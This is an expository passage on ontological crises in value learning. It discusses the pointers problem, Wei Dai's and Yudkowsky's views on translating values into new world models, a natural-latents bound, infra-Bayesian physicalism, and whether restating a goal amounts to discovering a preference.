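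### Values that depend on what is in one's own model

People's values seem to attach to things they can't directly observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagines a machine that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world has a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so he ranks that world level with a similar one that has no genocide, even though he would prefer the world without it. His values therefore depend on latent variables, which are the things in his model that he infers instead of observing, such as whether people in another country are alive. They can't be a function of the pictures, or of what he would say about them.

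This causes trouble when someone with a different model tries to act on his values. His latent variables may correspond to nothing in the new model, or to nothing in the world. He also can't always say what those variables equal, because he has never thought about most of the people his values cover. Readers used "the pointers problem" for several related problems, so Demski separated them in a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). The one that bears on ontology shifts is how to identify what a person values when it is defined only by its place in her model.

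*Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers on the subject often choose cases in which it is fairly obvious what people would want. Demski suggested a harder case, in which people justify almost everything they do by whether it makes their ancestors happy, and believe that their ancestors are still around to be happy or sad. Then they become convinced that the dead no longer exist. They could abandon every practice they had justified this way, continue the practices for their own sake, or reinterpret "making our ancestors happy" as something more abstract, like living as the ancestors would have wished. These people may always have given some credence to death being the end, so their discovery could be an ordinary update. But they would still have to reconstruct their preferences to fit their new view of the world. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* describes a believer who loses their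 faith and has to do the same.

Wei Dai argued in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that everybody faces this kind of crisis but has mostly managed to postpone it. He begins with a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model contains coins, furniture and people, and its utility function takes lists of these objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't process the new input. In Dai's view, people's everyday models also treat the self, other people and inanimate objects as basic. In these models, a person's pain is almost like a label attached to the person, but physics contains no such labels.

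Dai says people don't crash because they keep their old models and consult physics only for particular calculations. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a scanner without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain. Dai doubts that this will keep working if people can copy themselves or merge their minds, because they will then have to decide which copy counts as "me". He also takes seriously the possibility that there is no correct way to translate human values into the new ontology.

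Yudkowsky is more optimistic in *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on Arbital. He argues that learning what things are made of shouldn't by default change what we value, just as a new theory of astronomy still has to predict that the Sun will appear to rise tomorrow. His example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could conclude that warmth is an illusion and that nothing has ever been worth wanting. Or they could conclude that the moving particles are the warmth, and train themselves to think of warmth when they think of such motion. Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction as a rule, without predicting that people will follow it.

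This is sensible advice if the new model contains one good candidate for the valued thing. Giving up on warmth because it has parts would be a strange mistake. But the advice doesn't help the agent choose between rest mass and relativistic mass, or help someone with two exact copies decide which of them to care about as herself. It also applies equally whether the species discovered the nature of heat by experiment or by calculation.

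### When a counterpart must exist

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents help to identify which goals are easy to rescue. Suppose Alice can work out her variable from either of two observables alone, and Bob's variable accounts for everything the observables share. Bob's model must then contain Alice's variable. The temperature of a gas is one such variable.

Real concepts rarely meet such conditions exactly, so it matters that Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that tolerate small errors. A simple version is easy to derive. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the observables, and let $A$ and $B$ be Alice's and Bob's variables. $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $B$. $I(X_1;X_2 \mid B)$ is the information that the observables still share once someone knows $B$. Suppose that either observable alone leaves at most $r$ bits of uncertainty about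 $A$, and that the observables share at most $m$ bits given $B$. Then

$$H(A \mid B) = I(A;X_1 \mid B) + H(A \mid B, X_1) \le I(A;X_1 \mid B) + r$$

$$I(A;X_1 \mid B) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid B) + H(A \mid B, X_2) \le m + r$$

so Bob's variable leaves at most $m + 2r$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

If the observables are the two ends of a crystal, a jeweller can usually tell from either end whether the whole crystal is diamond or quartz. If each end leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the kind of crystal, and the ends still share 0.02 bits of information once Bob's variable is known, then his model determines the kind of crystal to within 0.04 bits. A collector who values diamonds whatever their origin can therefore expect to find them in any such model. But if neither end shows whether the stone came from a mine or a factory, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob's variable includes the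 stone's history. It doesn't guarantee that the variable includes the total weight either, because one end doesn't show it, although it's hard to imagine a useful physics without weight. Failing the conditions means only that Bob's model might lack a counterpart.

The theorem also applies only where both models give the same predictions, so it can't settle which successor to Newton's "mass" the agent should use for a fast object. Ontology shifts tend to raise questions about cases where the models disagree, or cases the old model never covered.

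### A domain made of computations

Kosoy has proposed a domain that no change of physics would affect. In her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs.

A mathematical operation takes such a hypothesis and derives which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if a different output from the program would have required a different physical state. Supposing a different output is counterlogical, but the hypotheses already assign credence to different outputs. The utility function depends only on which programs are running and what they output. The agent might replace atoms with fields, and fields with something nobody has thought of yet, but the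 list of running programs always has the same form.

The theory gives the agent one kind of hypothesis for both physics and mathematics. The agent can therefore learn from experiments and proofs without first deciding which kind of uncertainty each one removes, and its goal keeps its domain in both cases.

Someone still has to state the goal in terms of programs. That may suit a person who values minds and thinks a mind is a computation. It suits the diamond collector less well, because she would need a program such that running it means a diamond exists, and a sufficiently accurate simulation of a diamond would presumably count too. So her designer would have to restate the goal once, at the beginning. In her review, Kosoy names the "monotonicity principle" as the main caveat. It requires that running additional programs never makes a world worse. The agent therefore can't prefer that a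 computation not happen, which seems to rule out treating any experience as worse than no experience.

### Whether restating a goal is just more computation

Many apparent restatements arguably don't change the goal. People rarely have their whole goal in mind. "Collect diamonds" may be short for a fuller preference that the collector had all along, and that preference may already assign a definite value to carbon-14 lattices. If so, when she decides on reflection to exclude carbon-14, she has worked out something about her own preference, just as a person who factorizes 82,717 works out something about a number she already had. This fits how such decisions often feel. People say they have realized what they wanted, and they sometimes realize later that they were wrong.

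The argument depends on whether the stated goal is a compressed record of the preference or an approximate one. "The first thousand primes" is a compressed record of a long list, because anyone who knows what a prime is can calculate the list. A table of heights rounded to the nearest centimetre is an approximate record, and someone would have to measure the people again to recover the missing millimetres, because they can't be calculated from the table.

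If a goal is a compressed but complete record of what its designer wanted, working out what it implies about a new world model is a logical discovery. If the record is only approximate, the agent has to get the missing information from the designer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she wanted carbon-14 lattices included. It can ask her, and her answer leads to an ordinary Bayesian update about a preference that was fixed from the beginning. Restating the goal is then partly observation and partly calculation.

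Either way, something must fix the full preference before the shift. One can write it as

$$U^*(s) = R(a, s)$$

where $s$ is a description of a state in any world model, $a$ is the person's starting condition (her memories, feelings and habits of judgement), and $R$ is a procedure for reflecting on the description and returning a number. The starting condition is real enough, since her brain was in some particular state before she heard of isotopes. The procedure is more of a problem. It could be whatever she would decide after an hour's thought, or after ten years of studying chemistry, or after discussing the question with people who disagree. These may give different answers, and her starting condition may not single out any of them as the one that counts.

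$R$ also has to accept descriptions in terms she has never encountered, which for a Solomonoff agent means every program. It has to specify the order in which she considers things, unless the order makes no difference. Suppose she would exclude carbon-14 if she first thought about how long diamonds last, but include it if she first thought about chemical bonds, and would keep whichever answer she reached first. Then her preference has a definite value for carbon-14 only if something fixed the order in advance. Finally, $R$ has to settle on an answer. If Demski is right that an agent may never finish reconciling ontologies, her answers could still converge, as a logical inductor's prices do, but they could also keep changing forever.

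An agent whose goal is only a formula, like AIXI-atomic, has no such procedure unless somebody gives it one. Its designers may have a fuller preference, but the agent would need some reason to defer to them. De Blanc's corridor agent has a procedure if it uses his method and he specifies which local optimum to accept. It can then calculate its utilities for the longer corridor from its old goal and the two models. But if he had chosen a different measure of closeness, the agent might have calculated different utilities from the same goal.

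For people, the evidence is less clear. Someone may be confident that she discovered her preference when she excluded carbon-14. To check this, we would need to know what would have made her answer a mistake. If she would have reached the same answer by most reasonable routes, it makes sense to say she discovered her preference. If she would have been equally satisfied with the opposite answer after a different conversation, her preference didn't determine whether carbon-14 counted before she decided.
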